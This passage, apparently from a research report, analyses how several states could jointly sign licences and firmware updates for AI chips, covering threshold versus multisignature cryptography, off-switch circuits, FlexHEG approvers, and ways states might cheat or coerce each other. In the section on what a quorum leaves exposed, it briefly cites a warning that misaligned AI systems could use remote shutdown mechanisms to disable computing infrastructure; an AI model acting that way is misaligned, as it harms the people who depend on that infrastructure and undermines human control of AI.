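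But the old shares still work with each other. The numbers 4, 11 and 15 still give 11, and the chip cannot detect whether a signature was made with old or new shares. If A and B secretly kept their old shares, they and the expelled E could go on licensing chips without C, D or F. A burglar who found three old backups could do the same. Raising the threshold from three to four has the same weakness, because three old shares are still enough to sign.

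As Shamir put it in his paper, a share is only gone when its holder has made it inaccessible even to himself. Outsiders cannot verify that a state has deleted every copy. Replacing shares therefore protects well against thieves who steal from honest states, but poorly against former members who keep copies of their old shares. Shutting those members out requires chips that can stop trusting the old public key and a secure way to install a new one.

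### What the choice means for a chip

The table compares the two methods for a three-of-five rule. The first two rows assume Ed25519, a common kind of Schnorr signature that FROST can produce. The next two assume ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of a newer signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers.

| | Multisignature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| Public keys in the chip, Ed25519 | 160 bytes | 32 bytes |
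| Signatures per licence, Ed25519 | 192 bytes | 64 bytes |
| Public keys in the chip, ML-DSA-44 | 6.5 kB | 1.3 kB |
| Signatures per licence, ML-DSA-44 | 7.2 kB | 2.4 kB |
| Signature checks per licence | 3 | 1 |
| Does a licence show who signed? | Yes | No |
| Can a new state join without a change to the chip? | No | Yes, but old shares still work |

Storing five ML-DSA keys instead of one takes a few more kilobytes, which would not matter in most computers but might in the embedded design that puts a thousand separate licence checks on each chip. If each check held its own copy of all five keys, the chip would need 6.5 MB to store them, compared with 1.3 MB for one key per check.

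Whether the licence shows who signed it probably matters more. In the earlier example of cheating, C promised to refuse licences to a data centre and then secretly signed with A and B. With a multisignature, D and E could prove this if they got hold of one licence. A FROST signature does not reveal which members took part. Least Authority's *Ensuring the Secure Use of the FROST Protocol* describes this as a privacy benefit. It could protect a small state from retaliation after an unpopular shutdown, but in a treaty between rivals, the ability to catch cheats seems more important than anonymity.

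The methods can also be combined. The chip could count signatures from five states, while each state divides its key among several agencies and signs with FROST. Licences would then show which states had signed, and each state could replace its officials without changing the chips. A state still could not safely transfer its signing role to another state, because its former key holders might keep their shares.

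### Quantum computers and the state of the standards

A large quantum computer could break FROST, however many states share the key. In 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ML-DSA as its main standard for signatures that should withstand such an attack. A multisignature can use ML-DSA straight away, with each state signing separately, but signing jointly with one shared key is much harder.

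An ML-DSA signer checks each result and often has to discard it and start again, because some results would leak information about the key. This makes joint signing difficult, since the states signing together have to agree on whether to discard a result without showing it to each other. One approach is to hide the shares under large amounts of random noise, but *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) notes that this produces signatures of about 17 kB, which are roughly five times the standard size and don't fit the standard's format.

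*Efficient Threshold ML-DSA*, by Celi, del Pino and colleagues, describes a method for small groups that resembles the scientists' padlocks. For a three-of-five rule, the key is the sum of ten secrets, one for each possible group of three states, and each secret is held by all three members of its group. Any three states together hold all ten secrets, but any two lack the one held by the other three, so they cannot sign. Each state discards its own unsafe results, and the group then checks that the combined signature has the right form. Signing takes three rounds, and an attempt succeeds at least half the time.

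The number of secrets, like the number of padlocks, grows quickly as states are added. In groups of up to six, each state sends at most about 1 MB per signature, but with eight states a single attempt can require 70 MB. Because attempts occasionally fail even when every state is honest, a saboteur could falsely claim that its results were unsafe without immediately raising suspicion. Repeated failures would soon look suspicious, since the chance of ten honest attempts in a row all failing is less than one in a thousand.

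A regulator that already holds an ordinary ML-DSA key can also divide it among several states under this scheme. In principle, chips already sold with a single regulator's key in their silicon could come under joint control. Celi and colleagues estimate a security loss of 7 to 12 bits, which would make an attack up to about 4,000 times easier but still far from feasible. The larger risk is that the regulator keeps a copy of the original key.

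In *Quorus*, by Bienstock, de Castro and colleagues, the states instead perform the whole ML-DSA calculation jointly on hidden data. Bienstock and colleagues say the scheme can serve groups of up to about 64, provided a majority of the signers are honest. According to Celi and colleagues, three signers could then tolerate only one corrupt member, compared with two in their own scheme. That is a serious drawback for a three-of-five rule, which is meant to withstand two corrupt members.

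None of these methods is a standard yet. Connolly and colleagues state that their FROST specification is not a standard, although it represents the consensus of an internet research group on cryptography. In January 2026 NIST invited researchers to submit threshold schemes for public analysis. NIST lists 60 preview submissions in three phases up to October 2026, including FROST and three versions of threshold ML-DSA called Quorus, TALUS and Mithril. Mithril is the scheme by Celi and colleagues. NIST has not yet confirmed the deadlines for full submissions. According to Brandao and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, the process is due to end in a report that may include recommendations, but it may not lead to a standard.

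All three versions of threshold ML-DSA produce signatures that pass the existing standard's verification check, so a manufacturer could build that check into a chip now, without waiting for that report. The states could decide later how to sign jointly, and could switch methods if someone found a flaw.

### Signing times and human response times

Celi and colleagues timed their scheme on a laptop and between cloud computers on several continents. The calculations for one three-of-five signing attempt took each participant about 2.2 milliseconds. Most of the delay came from the distance between signers. Two signers in Taipei and Seoul completed an attempt in 27 milliseconds, while four in Taipei, Virginia and London needed 751 milliseconds. If half the attempts fail, those four would take about 1.5 seconds on average to produce a signature.

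*TALUS* (2026) reports similar computing times. With three signers and a stronger version of ML-DSA, the final calculation took 0.68 milliseconds, or about 4 milliseconds including preparation that the signers can do in advance. These figures exclude network delays, and the test used a slightly simpler version of the protocol than the one its designers specify.

Getting governments to approve a command takes far longer than signing it. If three of five states take 1.57 hours to approve a stop command, 1.5 seconds of signing adds less than 0.03% to the wait. Even if each state had an officer on duty who responded in a minute on average, three approvals would take 47 seconds, and signing would add about 3%. Signing speed is therefore not a reason to prefer one cryptographic method over another for emergency commands.

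Computers would sign routine licences without waiting for anyone. A million chips with the embedded design would need an estimated two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. At that rate, with half of all signing attempts failing, threshold ML-DSA under a three-of-five rule would keep about 100 laptop processor cores busy in each participating state. Each state would also have to send about 3.4 GB of data a second, compared with about 2 MB a second for FROST. A government could afford either, but threshold ML-DSA would need dedicated data links between rival states, and a broken link would interrupt renewals. The states could reduce the load by covering many licences with one signature, but the chip would then have to perform a more complicated check.

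## Jointly signed licences in the embedded off-switch and related chip proposals

Proposals for joint control of AI chips differ in when they require signatures. Some require them before a large training run can start. Petrie's embedded off-switch requires new ones for as long as a chip is in use, so signatories can also stop work that has already begun.

### Joint approval of training runs

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested dividing control over a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs. Regulators, independent auditors or an international body would cast digital votes and vetoes, and chips would process a workload only if every party had signed it. They called the idea speculative and thought only extreme scenarios might justify it. They cited the permissive action link, a lock on nuclear weapons, as a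 precedent.

Sastry and colleagues noted that requiring every signature would make it harder for a lone developer to impose a risk on everyone else, but would also give each veto holder enormous power over technical progress. As with licences, a single captured signatory could block a run.

The signatories also need to know enough about a run to judge it, and a developer may regard those details as trade secrets. Sastry and colleagues suggest looking into zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer might prove that a planned run stays below an agreed amount of computation without showing its code. Without such proofs, each additional signatory increases the risk of a leak.

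*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a treaty under which only states that regulate advanced AI to an international standard could import the best chips. The chips would start a frontier training run, meaning one larger than any before it, only after all parties had approved the workload. Belfield describes this as "akin to distributing a veto". He also lists remote enforcement as a possible feature of the same chips, in which a single counterparty renews the certificate that keeps a chip working. If the treaty adopted both, a frontier training run would need every party's approval to start, but one party could still stop the chips by refusing to renew their certificates.

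*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an earlier form of the idea, called "shareable execution control". Its simplest example is a computer system that runs only after several users enter their passwords. It also explains why a developer might agree to share control. If the fictional Alpha Institute worries about the risks that the Beta Institute might take, it can offer Beta some control over Alpha's system in exchange for similar control over Beta's.

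Belfield expected only a few companies to attempt frontier training runs, once or twice a year each, so officials could examine every request. A two-week review would add about 16% to the time needed for a 90-day run. Approving each job that uses a finished model, which Sastry and colleagues also mention, would take far more work. A signature given at the start of a run would not help if a danger appeared later.

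### The circuits in the off-switch

Petrie's design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block performs a simple step that the chip's computations depend on, such as adding numbers or sending a packet of data left or right according to the first digit of its address. Each block also generates its own nonce, checks its own licence and keeps its own allowance. A fault in one part of the chip spoils the overall computation, so the chip works normally only if every block has a licence.

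The circuit that checks signatures makes up most of a block and takes about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

Requiring several signatures would barely change these figures. A block could check three signatures one after another with the same circuit, so a three-of-five rule would need only a small counter and space for four more public keys. If each key takes 512 bits and each bit takes one transistor, the extra keys would enlarge the block by about 5%.

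Building the chips is harder. Petrie warns that thousands of blocks could complicate the physical layout, that a flaw in them could stop legitimate work, and that outsiders would trust them only after investigating in detail how the chips were designed and made. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began now, they would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. The public keys are part of the circuit, so governments would have to choose the signatories years before most of the chips were in use.

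Petrie names domestic regulators and the members of an international agreement as options, without choosing between them. In his earlier firmware paper, he argued that chipmakers should probably not decide who gets licences because, for example, they might fear bad publicity from refusing a customer. Chipmakers could still distribute licences that regulators had signed. But if they were the only distributors, they could withhold a licence that three states had approved, so chip owners would need a way to collect signatures directly from the states.

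Petrie now develops off-switches at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's page *James Petrie*. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described operating licences for chips as a proposal, and traced it to a 2024 report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank.

### One licence request under a three-of-five rule

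Petrie leaves the details of multi-party schemes to future work. The following example shows one way his quorum could operate.

When a block on the chip has nearly used up its allowance, it generates a 128-bit random number as its nonce. A small controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner forwards them to the five states. For a chip with 1,000 blocks, the nonces total about 16 kB, though Petrie puts the figure at about 10 kB. Petrie notes that this output may worry operators of data centres with no internet connection, because secret data could leave the same way. Under a quorum, these operators would be sending the nonces to several governments.

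The servers of states A, B and D then approve the request and sign, while C's server is offline and E's rejects it. The owner collects the three signatures and returns them to the chip, where the controller passes them to block 417. The block checks each signature against the public keys in its circuit, counts signatures from three different states and adds to its allowance. The owner's network and the controller can delay this exchange but can't forge a licence, so the states don't have to trust them.

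The states could not switch to FROST without changing Petrie's circuit, because FROST produces Schnorr signatures and the circuit checks ECDSA signatures. They could instead use a joint-signing method made for ECDSA.

The states also need to avoid issuing too many licences in total. Suppose each will sign up to two licences per block per day. An owner could get three by asking A, B and C for one, A, D and E for another, and B, C and D for the last, since no state would sign more than twice. To prevent this, the states could divide the day into two periods and each sign at most once per block in each period. Two licences for the same period would need six signatures, and five states can give only five. The states wouldn't have to see each other's records, but they would have to know which block each request was for. A random nonce doesn't reveal that, though Petrie also describes a version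 that combines the block's identity with a counter.

A quorum also makes it less likely that lost keys will disable the chips permanently, since three states would have to lose all their copies.

When the states refuse, the chips may not stop when expected, because each block's allowance is measured in operations, not hours. An allowance for 12 hours at full speed lasts 24 hours at half speed, and an idle chip that stays powered on can keep its allowance even longer. The delays calculated earlier apply only to chips running constantly at full speed. For other chips, a refusal limits how much more computing they can do, but not when they must stop.

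### What a quorum leaves exposed

NVIDIA opposes hardware kill switches, arguing that they create single points of failure. It cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device that gave the US government a way to read messages and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. Sastry and colleagues similarly warn that criminals or misaligned AI systems could use a remote shutdown mechanism to disable computing infrastructure.

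A three-of-five rule partly addresses this objection, because no single key can stop or license the chips. But the chips would still share circuits, so a design error could affect all of them however many states held keys. Petrie proposes putting several different kinds of block in each chip. This makes the protection harder to bypass, but because every block has to work, each added design could also cause a mistaken shutdown.

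Using different designs for different blocks also complicates the quorum. Petrie suggests that some blocks guard against quantum computers by using a secret shared with the authorizer instead of a public key. Anyone who knows that secret can produce a valid licence for the block, so if all five states knew it, each could license the block alone. To prevent this, the block would need a separate secret for each state and would have to count how many states had approved.

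### How many licences the states would have to sign

The earlier estimate of two billion licences a day, which assumes 1,000 blocks per chip, comes from a footnote in which Petrie shows that a random nonce would almost never repeat. The footnote gives a five-year total of 36 trillion licences, but two billion a day adds up to only 3.65 trillion. The larger total would fit chips with 10,000 blocks, the number he uses when estimating the area the blocks take up. The error doesn't affect his point about nonces, but with 10,000 blocks per chip, the signing servers would have to sign about 231,000 licences a second instead of 23,000.

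Under a three-of-five rule, each state needs enough capacity to sign every licence, because any two of the others might be absent. If one hardware security module could sign 10,000 licences a second, each state would need three modules for the smaller load and 24 for the larger one, and a government could afford either. If each licence lasted three days, the load would fall to a sixth, but chips in constant use could take up to three days to stop.

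Restarts create a larger peak in demand. A block loses its allowance when the power goes off, so a data centre with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks on each would need 100 million licences after a power cut. If the states could sign 23,000 a second on top of their routine work, they would need 72 minutes to license the whole site.

The states could reduce the work by issuing one licence per chip, as in Petrie's firmware design. That would cut the number of licences from two billion a day to two million, but it would remove the thousands of separate checks that make the embedded design harder to bypass.

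Alternatively, each state could sign once for a list of nonces, and each block would check that its own nonce is on the list. A standard technique called a Merkle tree lets a block do this without reading the whole list. It uses a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that is infeasible to forge. The owner hashes the nonces in pairs, then hashes the resulting fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this until one fingerprint is left, which the states sign. A block then needs only the signatures and the few fingerprints that connect its nonce to the signed one. For 1,000 nonces it needs ten fingerprints, because ten rounds of pairing can cover 1,024 nonces.

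The table assumes a million chips split equally among ten data centres, with 1,000 blocks per chip, two renewals a day and 32-byte fingerprints.

| What one licence covers | Licences a day | Extra data for each block |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 2 billion | none |
| One chip | 2 million | 320 bytes |
| One data centre | 20 | 864 bytes |

Each block would also need a circuit to compute fingerprints. If that circuit were as large as the one that checks signatures, 10,000 blocks would take up about 1% of the chip instead of 0.5%.

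Officials could approve 20 licences a day in person, but not two billion. A data centre could also restart with a single licence, although waiting for three officials to approve it might take longer than the 72 minutes automatic signing would need.

Large batches make partial refusals harder, though. Suppose state A wants to exclude 500 chips from a data centre's list and state B wants to keep them. With a multisignature, each state could sign its own list, and a block would accept a licence that appeared on three of the lists. With a threshold signature, three states would have to agree on one list before they could sign.

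Chips that share a licence also lose their authorization at the same time. If chips have separate 12-hour licences that expire at evenly spread times, and their owner renews each one at the last moment, a six-hour network failure stops half of them. If they share one licence, the same failure has a 50% chance of stopping the whole data centre.

### Slowing the chips in steps

Petrie's design makes the chip unusable when a block's allowance reaches zero. O'Gara and colleagues mention reducing the chip's capacity as an alternative, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) presents circuit designs that could do this. Ma and Forzani tested the circuits in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, but have not built them.

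Their circuits restrict the chip's memory system, because AI programs run slowly when data arrives late. They can shrink the cache, a store of recently used data, or make the chip wait longer for data from it. They can also limit how fast the cache sends data and how many parts of a smaller memory the chip can use at once. The strongest settings cut performance by up to 80%. A setting changes in one clock cycle, and the chip settles at its new speed within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles. Ma and Forzani convert 80,000 cycles to about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second it is 57 microseconds. Either delay would be negligible compared with the hours that governments need to decide.

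The setting that slows a chip most depends on what the chip is doing. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by 80% while a language model was reading its input, but by only 3% while it was writing its answer. Making the cache eight times slower to respond reduced performance by 3% during reading and 80% during writing. A command to slow an AI system would therefore have to change both settings.

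Ma and Forzani also tried the four restrictions on six other programs, including scientific and graphics software. With one exception, these generally slowed much less than the language models, whereas switching off some of the chip's processing cores slowed almost everything. A hospital or laboratory could therefore continue some of its other work while its AI programs ran slowly.

The simulated AI workloads all came from running finished models, so the effect on training is unknown. If training slowed by 80% too, 100,000 chips would do the work of 20,000, and a 90-day run would take 450 days. That slowdown would give governments time to investigate, but it is much weaker than the 1% limit in the RAND scheme.

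Combining throttling with jointly signed licences would let a chip's speed depend on how many states agree. For example, a chip could run at full speed on a licence with at least four of five signatures, at a fifth of its speed with three, and not at all with fewer. The table shows the chance of each outcome for a captor with the invented 10% chance of controlling each state.

| What the captor wants to do | States it must control | Chance of success |
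|---|---|---|
| Slow other people's chips to a fifth | 2 | 8.1% |
| Stop other people's chips | 3 | 0.86% |
| Run its own chips at a fifth of their speed | 3 | 0.86% |
| Run its own chips at full speed | 4 | 0.046% |

Under a plain three-of-five rule, the captor would have a 0.86% chance of being able to run its own chips at full speed, about 19 times its chance under the graded rule. But the graded rule would also let any two states slow everyone's chips, though stopping them would still take three.

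The graded rule would also allow a slightly faster response. If each state takes two hours on average to decide, the second refusal arrives after 0.9 hours and the third after 1.57. The slowdown could therefore begin 40 minutes before a full stop, although each chip would still use up its current licence first. Multisignatures suit this arrangement better because the chip can count the signers. With threshold signatures, the states would need a separate shared key for each speed.

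## State approvers in the FlexHEG proposal

James Petrie's off-switch would let states decide only whether a chip may run. FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) would also let them decide what a chip may compute. It has the most detailed published plan for dividing that decision among states. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned a three-part study of the idea, published in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues wrote the overview, and Petrie and Onni Aarne wrote the parts on hardware and international uses.

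FlexHEG would put each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. This processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can read, encrypt or block whatever goes in or out. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device wipes its secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

The guarantee processor's firmware would contain a ruleset. For example, one rule might block chips from training a model with more than a set amount of computation unless the model passed certain safety checks. A ruleset is generally the same for everyone, unlike an operating licence, which an authority can grant to one owner and refuse to another. States have to replace the firmware to change the ruleset, so control over the chips depends on who can approve an update.

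No secure version of this hardware is publicly known. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, which would not meet all the security requirements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that a version for existing chips would take two to four years if it proved easy to integrate. Chips with the protection built in would take about four to eight years to displace older ones in frontier AI development.

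### How the guarantee processor counts approvals

Petrie and Aarne give a short program for checking an update. Its inputs are the new firmware, a batch of signatures labelled with their signers' names, a list of authorized signers and their public keys, and the required number of signatures, k. Under a three-of-five rule, the guarantee processor would work as follows:

1. It computes the firmware's hash, or fingerprint.
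2. It takes the first signature and skips it if the signer isn't on the list or already has a valid signature in the count.
3. It checks the signature against the hash and the signer's public key, and adds the signer to the count if the signature is valid.
4. It accepts the update as soon as the count reaches three. Otherwise it moves on to the next signature, and rejects the update if none are left.

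Suppose the batch contains signatures from A, A again, F, B and D. The processor counts A once, ignores F because F isn't on the list, and accepts the update when it reaches D, the third valid signer. Because the scheme is a multisignature, anyone can see which states approved the new rules.

The program has no step for withdrawing a signature. If A and B sign a draft in January and then change their minds, C can still bring it into force by signing it in June. The states could prevent this by putting an expiry date in every draft. Chips that block rollback to older versions would also reject the draft once they had installed a newer one.

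An update can also change the list of signers and the value of k. Under a three-of-five rule, A, B and C could approve an update that removes D and E, and then govern the chips without them. Someone who controlled three states for a day could therefore take permanent control of the chips.

Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different kinds of update. Replacing the whole system might need a supermajority, while a smaller majority could adjust a number within a range the rules already permit. Changing the thresholds would have to meet the highest threshold, because otherwise a smaller group could lower the threshold for an update it lacked the votes to approve.

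### When every approver has to sign

In Aarne and Petrie's basic configuration, every rule change needs the signatures of all the approvers, who would probably be major states or groups of states. Each update sets its own lifetime, such as three months, after which the chip locks down until its owner installs a new update. If the approvers can't agree on new rules, a majority can extend the current update.

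The table shows how this divides power, using the same invented 10% chance that a captor gains control of any one approver.

| What the captor wants to do | With three approvers | With five approvers |
|---|---|---|
| Impose new rules | needs 3 (0.1%) | needs 5 (0.001%) |
| Block every rule change | needs 1 (27%) | needs 1 (41%) |
| Extend the current rules | needs 2 (2.8%) | needs 3 (0.86%) |
| Make all chips lock down | needs 2 (2.8%) | needs 3 (0.86%) |

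Aarne and Petrie favour unanimity because it makes rules hard to change for political ends. States would adopt a rule only if they all agreed that a risk justified it. They accept that this lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide whether a new restriction passes.

Suppose the tightest limits on training runs that five states would accept are 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 units of computation, and each state would rather have no limit than a tighter one. The tightest limit that all five will sign is 10. If four signatures were enough, the limit could be 5, and with three it could be 3. Adding a sixth approver can only loosen the unanimous limit or leave it unchanged.

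Once a limit is in force, the veto can instead block attempts to loosen it. If the limit is 3 and four states want to raise it to 5, the most cautious state can refuse, and the limit stays at 3 for as long as a majority keeps extending it. Unanimity therefore favours existing rules, which would make the first ruleset unusually important.

Smaller states may see little reason to join a system in which only powerful states are approvers. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these states could act together as one approver. Twenty small states might hold shares of a single key, for instance, with 11 needed to sign. Any ten of them, but no fewer, could then block a rule change for the whole world.

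Unanimity also makes lost keys more dangerous. If one approver destroys its key, no update can pass, including one that would replace the key. A majority could keep extending the current firmware, but nobody could repair its flaws. The 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues lists stolen and deleted keys among its open questions. Four approvers could be allowed to replace the fifth's key, but they could then use this power to remove a state that kept voting against them.

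### Supermajorities and the demand for a veto

The main alternative is to let a majority or supermajority of votes change the rules. States could hold different numbers of votes, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinational companies might have enough bargaining power to negotiate votes of their own.

Agreement is much more likely when a rule needs the support of a supermajority of states rather than all of them. If, for illustration, each of five states has an independent 80% chance of supporting a proposed rule, all five support it only 33% of the time, but at least four do so 74% of the time. The gap grows as more states join. With ten states, all ten support the rule only 11% of the time, while at least eight do so 68% of the time.

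The four could also combine against the fifth by writing a ruleset that applies to everyone but harms only that state. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the new rules slow down a type of chip or AI model that one state uses more than the others. The majority might do this because of a political dispute, or to make a leading AI developer share its technology.

The FlexHEG proposal predicts that major states will demand enough votes to block any change, which would in effect make them approvers. A state that didn't know whether it would end up in the minority might accept a supermajority rule as protection against anyone else becoming too powerful. The leading AI powers are the least likely to have that uncertainty, because a rule against concentrated power would be aimed at them.

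As a compromise, the approvers could agree unanimously to keep the limit on training runs between 3 and 10 units, then let any three of five choose a number in that range. A majority could then tighten the limit quickly after a warning, without restricting any state more than it had agreed to in advance.

### How quickly new rules take effect

Signing an update doesn't make anyone install it. A state could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter ruleset and keep using the old one in the meantime. If chips allowed owners to reinstall old firmware, a state could also prove that it had the latest rules and then secretly revert to the old ones. Expiry dates, enforced by the guarantee processor with a protected clock, would limit such delays. Because the limit would be measured in time rather than operations, owners could not extend it by leaving their chips idle.

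The limit may still be too long for an emergency. Suppose each of five approvers takes ten days on average to approve a new rule, with independent and exponentially distributed times as before. Three signatures take 7.8 days on average, and all five take 22.8. If the current update lasts 90 days and the approvers finish at a random point in that period, owners can ignore the new rule for another 45 days on average. The total delay averages about 53 days if three approvers must sign and 68 if all five must.

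Aarne and Petrie expect early updates to last perhaps a month, so that developers can fix bugs quickly, and later ones to last longer. The approvers could shorten the lifetime again if AI began to advance faster, but only through another update. In an emergency, an update that shortened the lifetime would take effect no sooner than one that imposed a new rule.

Petrie and Aarne also describe a quicker method, in which each chip needs a regularly renewed licence that states the lowest firmware version it may run. Once the approvers had agreed on version 13, they would stop licensing chips to run version 12. With one-day licences, the average wait would fall to about 8 days if a majority had to approve and 23 days if all of them did. Almost all of that wait would be time spent reaching agreement.

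Frequent licences are a burden for data centres without an internet connection. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering them through a data diode, a one-way link, so that nothing secret can leave by the same route. Petrie's embedded off-switch could not use a data diode this way, because its chips have to send out a nonce for every licence.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues proposed a milder alternative to expiry. Up-to-date chips could be set not to work with outdated ones, or not to send them the most advanced AI models. The researchers were unsure whether this would give owners enough reason to update.

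### How two blocs could hold a third hostage

Expiry lets a dissatisfied approver threaten the others. If every update and extension needed all the signatures, one state could refuse to sign anything until the others met its demands, and if they held out, every chip would lock down when the current update expired. The threat would be most credible from a state that had secretly broken the protection on its own chips, because its chips would keep running while everyone else's stopped.

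Letting one approver extend the current update would remove this threat but allow a different abuse. If three blocs, A, B and C, agreed on stricter rules in version 13, A could also sign a secret extension of version 12 and use it in some of its data centres. The chips there cannot detect that version 13 exists, so they would continue under the old rules.

Requiring two of the three blocs to sign an extension prevents A from cheating alone. But A and B can together block an extension of the update, so they can threaten a lockdown unless C accepts new rules that favour them. They can't impose those rules themselves because a rule change needs C's signature, but the threat may be enough to make C sign.

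A and B would also suffer in an ordinary lockdown, which makes the threat less believable. However, they could secretly sign an extension and install it only on their own chips, which would keep running while C's stopped. If the extension was valid for every chip with the same firmware, C could restart its chips with a single leaked copy. A leaked copy would not help C if each extension was valid only for specific chips.

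With three blocs, no threshold for extensions prevents both lockdowns and secret extensions. Requiring one signature makes a lockdown hard but secret extensions easy, and requiring three does the opposite. A larger group of approvers helps somewhat, because more of them would have to conspire. With five approvers under majority rule, either abuse would take three.

Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome the power to hold the system hostage, since a group of states could use it to demand a fair share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules. The signatures would also give this power to a group with worse demands.

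### Preventing secret extensions

One remedy is remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report of the firmware version it is running. If the chips also can't be returned to older versions, a state that has shown its chips to be up to date can't secretly undo the update. But a state with 100,000 chips might put 5,000 in a hidden data centre and claim they went missing in transit, and attestation from the other 95,000 would not help detect them.

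The states could refuse to license missing chips, but they would also need to prove to each other that nobody had secretly issued a licence. According to Petrie and Aarne, proving that a state has not signed something would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds its key.

Aarne and Petrie suggest putting each approver's private key inside a guarantee processor. The processor would add a serial number or time stamp to everything it signed, and would not sign an update or extension that conflicted with one it had already signed. Suppose version 12 expires on 31 March, and all three blocs sign version 13 for April to June. If A then tries to extend version 12 to the end of June, its processor won't sign the extension. If A signs the extension first, its processor won't sign version 13, and B and C will notice.

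If these devices worked perfectly, extensions would need only one signature. Version 13 exists only if all three blocs have signed it, so none of their devices would still extend version 12. A and B also could no longer coerce C by refusing to sign an extension, because C could extend the current rules alone. The drawback is that a single bloc could keep the old rules in force for everyone in an emergency.

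Under a supermajority rule where an update needs four of five signatures, one signature would not be enough for an extension, because the state that didn't sign the update could still extend the old version. To prevent this, the signatures needed for an update and for an extension must add up to more than the number of approvers, so that at least one approver would have to sign both.

Urgent repairs complicate the design. If someone finds a dangerous flaw in February, the blocs will want version 13 to replace version 12 immediately, so the devices have to permit some overlap between the two versions. A could exploit this by secretly signing a long extension of version 12 before it signed version 13. Numbering each bloc's signatures consecutively would let the others detect this. If A's signature on version 13 was its 27th and the others had seen only 25 before it, they would know that one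 was missing.

The scheme also requires that no copy of the key exist outside such a device, because a state with a private backup could sign whatever it liked. Without a backup, however, a hardware fault could leave a state unable to sign. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

### Falling back to a baseline ruleset

Chips with expired rules could revert to a baseline ruleset instead of stopping completely. This ruleset would be a permanent set of permitted computations that no later update can take away, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. It might allow a small group of chips to run any computation and a larger group to run particular programs, such as an AI model that the authorities had approved as safe.

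The 2024 report explains how chips could limit the size of the groups they work in. Before working together, the chips would confirm which of them belonged to the group and check that its total computing speed was below the limit. They would then exchange data with anything outside the group only very slowly, which would make it impractical to combine many small groups into a large one.

If each chip performed 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second and the baseline allowed groups of 1,000, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take one group almost eight years, but the same chips could easily serve an existing AI model. The limit would need a safety margin, because better methods keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given level of ability.

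A baseline would make a refusal to sign much less harmful. If the baseline covered most uses other than AI research, the approvers might not need extensions. States might also accept a supermajority rule, because they could fall back on the baseline whenever they disliked the new rules. However, Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier AI research indefinitely.

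The baseline's permanence protects owners, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. If the baseline has a loophole, the approvers can't force anyone to install a fix. An approved model may turn out to be dangerous years later, and a state that could approve models by itself could exempt itself from the common rules. Petrie and Aarne add that a generous baseline would weaken the whole system, while a very strict one would hardly differ from a lockdown. The baseline would also limit how far the states could slow the chips in an emergency.

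### Limits on future rules

David Dalrymple, who developed the original FlexHEG concept, wanted each ruleset to restrict later ones, so that approvers could change the rules but could never, for instance, require chips to report back to a government. A state with this guarantee might worry less about losing a vote.

Petrie and colleagues judge it infeasible for early versions of the chip to block prohibited updates on their own. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognise them in any future update. These definitions would sit in a layer of firmware that nobody could change, so engineers would have to get them right the first time. A ban on rules that unfairly disadvantage a particular state would be even harder to express in code.

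A more practical option is what Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, which lets the rules become looser but not stricter. Designers could build one by making updates voluntary, since owners would install only those that gave them more freedom. But the approvers could not tighten the rules in response to a newly discovered danger, and owners could ignore repairs that closed a loophole.

Ratchets make most sense if the first rules are very strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious AI incident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves its extent unclear. New chips might at first block all large computations except a few that the approvers considered safe, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned more. If approval had to be unanimous, the most cautious state would decide how quickly the restrictions ended.

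### A veto over AI development, and licences that any state can sign

Aarne and Petrie also consider accepting that a single state could halt everyone's chips, which has so far been treated as a fault to correct. They argue that if advanced AI could endanger all of humanity, it may be right for development to continue only with the consent of every major party. Research chips would then lock down whenever one approver refused to renew the rules, while chips that serve the public would fall back to a baseline ruleset and keep running.

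This would be a strong brake, but it assumes that every refusal reflects a sincere judgement about safety. A state that was behind in AI could halt research to catch up, and a state with hidden, unrestricted chips would gain ground while the halt lasted. The plan also depends on chips distinguishing research from ordinary use, which is one reason a baseline ruleset is hard to build.

For operating licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest nearly the opposite: a licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running. As with the one-of-five rule described earlier, these states could not cut one another off, but each could license its own chips without limit.

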